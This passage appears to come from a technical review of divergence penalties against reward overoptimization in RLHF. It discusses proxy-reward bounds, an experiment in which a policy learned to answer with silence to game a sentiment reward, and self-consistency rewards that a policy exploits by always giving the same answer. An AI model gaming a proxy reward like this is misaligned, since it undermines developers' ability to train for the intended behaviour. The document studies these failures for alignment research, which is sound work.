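Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, start from something easier to measure, the correlation r between proxy and true reward on the reference policy's own behavior. Their theorem gives a lower limit on the true gain:

true gain ≥ (1/r) × [proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × chi-squared divergence)]

Both gains are measured in standard deviations under the reference policy. If r is 0.8, the square root of 1 − r² is 0.6. A proxy gain of 1.5 at a chi-squared divergence of 4 then guarantees a true gain of (1.5 − 0.6 × 2)/0.8 = 0.375. The theorem doesn't depend on why the proxy is wrong. Sparse data and a badly chosen reward both lower r, so the theorem also covers a badly chosen reward, which pessimism about sparse data can't.

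For tasks with many steps, the divergence has to compare how often two policies visit each state and take each action there. A penalty on actions alone can miss large changes in the states a policy visits. For example, in a simulator of diabetes treatment, a proxy reward puts too much weight on the cost of insulin. A policy that gives slightly less insulin at each step stays close to the reference policy's actions but takes the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range.

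Laidlaw and colleagues tested the penalties in five environments. The table covers three of these environments and gives each method's median true reward over five random seeds, using the best penalty strength for that method. Higher is better, and the glucose scores are in thousands.

| Penalty | Glucose | Pandemic control | RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −599.0 | −29.57 | 9.16 |
| KL, actions | −73.4 | −12.20 | 16.81 |
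| Chi-squared, actions | −74.8 | −12.29 | 16.94 |
| KL, states and actions | −48.9 | −11.73 | same as actions |
| Chi-squared, states and actions | −47.6 | −11.17 | same as actions |
| Reference policy, no training | −72.6 | −12.26 | 16.37 |

Penalizing visited states clearly helped in the glucose task, where penalizing actions did no better than the unchanged reference policy. In RLHF, the two kinds of penalty are identical because the whole response counts as one action. Chi-squared divergence beat KL divergence in RLHF by only 0.13, less than the standard deviation of 0.27 between the KL runs. The experiment shows that RLHF needed some penalty, but it is weak evidence about which one. The researchers also chose each penalty strength by its true reward, so the experiment doesn't show that a developer who can't measure true reward would find a good setting.

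The difference between actions and states will matter more for language models that use tools or hold long conversations, because a small change in each message can lead to situations the reference policy would rarely reach.

### Close to an imitator, far from people

A policy can be close in KL divergence to a reference policy trained on human text and still be far from the people who wrote that text. Suppose human teachers never respond to a student with silence, but a model trained to imitate them can't rule silence out and gives it a probability of 0.1 percent. The divergence of the teachers from the imitator is only 0.001 nats, and a policy that copies the imitator has a divergence of zero from it. Yet the policy's divergence from the teachers is infinite, because it sometimes responds with silence, which they never do.

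*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) argues that reinforcement learning can amplify such leftover probabilities. In the example, a policy that is always silent diverges from the imitator by only 6.9 nats.

Their main theorem concerns an ideal imitator that weights every computable explanation of human behavior, with more weight on those with shorter programs. In a new situation, this imitator must give some weight to the possibility that people would start doing any given simple thing. If a policy switches to that behavior, the low weight adds to its KL divergence from the imitator only once. For a weight of 2⁻²⁰, the increase is at most 13.9 nats however long the behavior lasts, or 0.0014 nats per token over 10,000 tokens.

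The theorem shows that policies with nearly the highest possible reward are simple in this sense, so a fairly small KL budget is enough to reach them. More training data makes simple new situations rarer, but the safe KL budget grows extremely slowly as data is added. Real language models are not ideal imitators, and nobody could run the one in the theorem, so the result shows that a danger exists but not how large it is for any existing system.

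To test the idea, Cohen and colleagues trained a policy to play a teacher in a conversation, with the language model Mixtral as both the student and the reference policy. The reward was the positive sentiment of the student's replies, on a scale from 0 to 1. They built the network so that its total divergence from the reference policy could not exceed 10 or 20 nats over a 256-token conversation.

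With a KL budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing too, and the sentiment model scored each empty reply a neutral 0.5. Much of the policy's KL divergence from Mixtral came from the first few silences. Once they were part of the conversation, Mixtral itself predicted more of the same, so staying silent added little divergence. With 10 nats, the policy moved toward silence but couldn't become fully silent. GPT-3.5 judged the untrained model's conversations better than the 20-nat policy's 88.7 percent of the time, and better than the 10-nat policy's 84.7 percent of the time.

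A divergence of 10 nats corresponds to a factor of about 22,000. The researchers doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who keeps answering with silence, so they infer, without having measured it, that the policy was further from human conversation than from Mixtral. The reward was also poor, which explains why silence scored well at all. But the experiment clearly shows that a small limit on total divergence can permit a large change in behavior.

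It also shows that divergence per token can be misleading. When the researchers lengthened the conversations but kept the total budget fixed, the share of empty replies stayed about the same with a budget of 10 nats and rose with a budget of 20. The average divergence per token had fallen, but the policy behaved no more like the reference model.

Their proposed remedy is a pessimistic imitator, which would keep several plausible models of human behavior and give each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. If three models give silence probabilities of 0, 0.1 and 0.2 percent, the result is 0, and no policy with a finite divergence from the imitator can choose silence. These lowest probabilities add up to less than 1, and the system asks a person for help with the remaining probability. If the true description of human behavior is among the plausible models, a policy that stays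 close to the pessimistic imitator is guaranteed to be at least as close to people. Nobody yet knows a practical way to build such an imitator for language.

### When a program checks the answers

If a program can check each answer, the reward has no learned error, and the bounds above are no longer a reason to stay close. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that the GRPO objective used to train DeepSeek-R1 includes a KL penalty, but that some work from 2025 recommends dropping it as too conservative for long chains of reasoning. *Adaptive Entropy-Sparing for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) still presents the penalized form as standard but omits the penalty from its GRPO formulas for readability. A published objective is therefore weak evidence of how strong a penalty developers use.

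When answers can be checked, one can calculate how far a policy must move from the reference policy to always answer correctly. The closest such policy is the reference policy restricted to its correct answers. Its KL divergence from the reference policy is −ln(p), where p is the reference policy's success rate. This is 0.7 nats for a question that the reference policy answers correctly half the time, 2.3 nats at 10 percent and 6.9 nats at 0.1 percent. A single KL limit for all questions can therefore be too tight for the hard ones and looser than necessary for the easy ones.

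When the checker is imperfect, overoptimization is possible again. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) notes that a KL penalty limits how much the policy changes but not in which direction. The penalty does not depend on whether an accepted answer is correct, so if the reference policy writes correct answers and wrongly accepted ones equally often, the penalty does not favor the correct ones.

Some methods have no answer key and reward the answer that most of the model's own attempts agree on. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) shows that the usual penalty for moving away from the reference policy, summed over tokens, then encourages the policy to change only the final answer. Suppose the penalty is 0.8 for making a token almost certain when the reference policy gives it a probability of 0.2. The total is then about 4 for five answer tokens and about 400 for 500 reasoning tokens. The policy can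 therefore raise its reward with little penalty by always giving the same answer, whatever its reasoning.

Other experiments with unverified rewards also found limited benefits from a KL penalty. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026) rewarded models for their own certainty. On one of the smaller models, a KL penalty slowed the collapse in response length but didn't prevent it. *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (2026) added the penalty for tasks such as proofs, where no program could check the result. A stronger penalty helped the model keep writing out its reasoning instead of shortening it to almost nothing. The case for dropping the penalty is strongest when the reward comes from a reliable check, and these results don't support dropping it for weaker rewards.

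### Can staying close make exploitation worse?

In *Pessimism's Paradox*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) claim that more cautious initial training can lead to more exploitation later. They trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model with DPO at three values of β, where a higher β keeps the policy closer to the reference. They then trained each version further against the average score of three small reward models, and measured true performance by accuracy on grade-school math problems.

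The paper's measure of damage is the Goodhart gap, summed over the periods of training when it is positive. The gap is the proxy reward minus the true accuracy, each divided by its starting value. The totals were 31.1 for β = 0.310, 43.0 for β = 1.000 and 145.8 for β = 2.379. The paper describes this as a perfect correlation with p below 0.05.

Three results can't support that p-value. They can be ordered in six ways, two of which are perfectly increasing or decreasing, so chance would give a perfect ordering one time in three. The researchers report no repeated runs with other random seeds, which would show how much the totals vary at a single β.

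The experiment also changed both stages at once. The penalty in the second stage was proportional to the same β, which was almost eight times as high in the most cautious version. Even if the trend is real, the first stage may not be its cause.

The damage measure has another problem. The gap was negative for most of the training, which by definition means that accuracy had grown more than the proxy score in relative terms, but the researchers interpret it the opposite way. In the run with the lowest β, the gap fell as far as −3 million. The researchers added about 0.00000012 to the starting value to avoid dividing by zero, so if measured accuracy started at zero and later reached 36 percent, the division would give about 3 million. That would explain the extreme values, and it would also mean that the three totals are not on a common scale. Because the totals ignore negative gaps, a run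 with huge negative values can easily have the lowest total.

The proposed explanation doesn't fit the measurements well either. Sahoo and colleagues suggest that a high β lowers the entropy of the policy's output, making it less varied, and that this leads the policy to the reward models' blind spots. But entropy before the second stage was between 0.81 and 0.82 in all three versions, and it rose during that stage in the version with the highest β. The paper's proof that entropy falls as β rises ends with a formula in which entropy rises. Disagreement between the reward models did increase with β, from 1.80 to 2.09, even though the responses moved slightly closer to the reward models' training data. That result may be worth testing again with more settings and a fixed penalty in the second stage. So far, the paper gives little reason to think that staying closer causes more exploitation.

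### From offline results to a number

The settings used in offline reinforcement learning don't transfer to RLHF. TD3+BC's constant of 2.5 applies to distances between motor commands, and Wu and colleagues tuned BRAC's penalties separately for each robot. Dai and colleagues argue that a suitable KL strength is hard to find even within RLHF, because the penalty doesn't depend on where the reward model is accurate.

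The coverage theorems transfer more usefully, because they predict how the safe distance should change with the amount of data. In the guarantee for χPO, the loss depends on the coverage number C divided by the number of comparisons, so four times as many comparisons should allow a C four times as large for the same loss. For best-of-n sampling, C is roughly n/2, so one could choose among four times as many responses, which adds about 1.4 nats of KL divergence.

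This rough argument also predicts diminishing returns from adding comparisons. If the number of responses can grow in proportion to the number of comparisons M, the safe KL divergence grows as ln M. The true reward grows at best as √KL, and therefore at best as √(ln M). Aouad and colleagues found almost exactly this relation. The agreement is encouraging, but the theory gives only the shape of the curve, and the starting point has to be measured on each system.

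Laidlaw and colleagues' theorem gives a numerical limit on KL divergence from the reference policy if we assume that proxy scores are normal under that policy and that training reaches the exact solution of the RLHF objective. At a KL divergence of K, the proxy gain is then √(2K) standard deviations and the chi-squared divergence is e^(2K) − 1. The guaranteed true gain stays positive only up to about 0.9 nats if the correlation between proxy and true reward is 0.8, and up to about 1.4 nats if it is 0.9.

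These limits are far below the distances developers use. Ziegler and colleagues let some policies move 10 nats. The limits are so low because the theorem covers the worst true reward compatible with the correlation. If the proxy and the true reward were jointly normal, the true reward would keep rising however far the policy moved. A developer who followed the limit would be safe from a decline below the reference policy but would probably give up most of the possible improvement.

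A less cautious limit requires judging the policy's responses at several distances. This takes many judgments near the peak, where quality changes slowly. To detect a drop in the win rate from 60 to 55 percent with reasonable reliability, a developer would need about 1,500 independent human judgments at each of the two distances. The result would apply only to that policy, reward model and set of prompts, so a new reward model would require new judgments.
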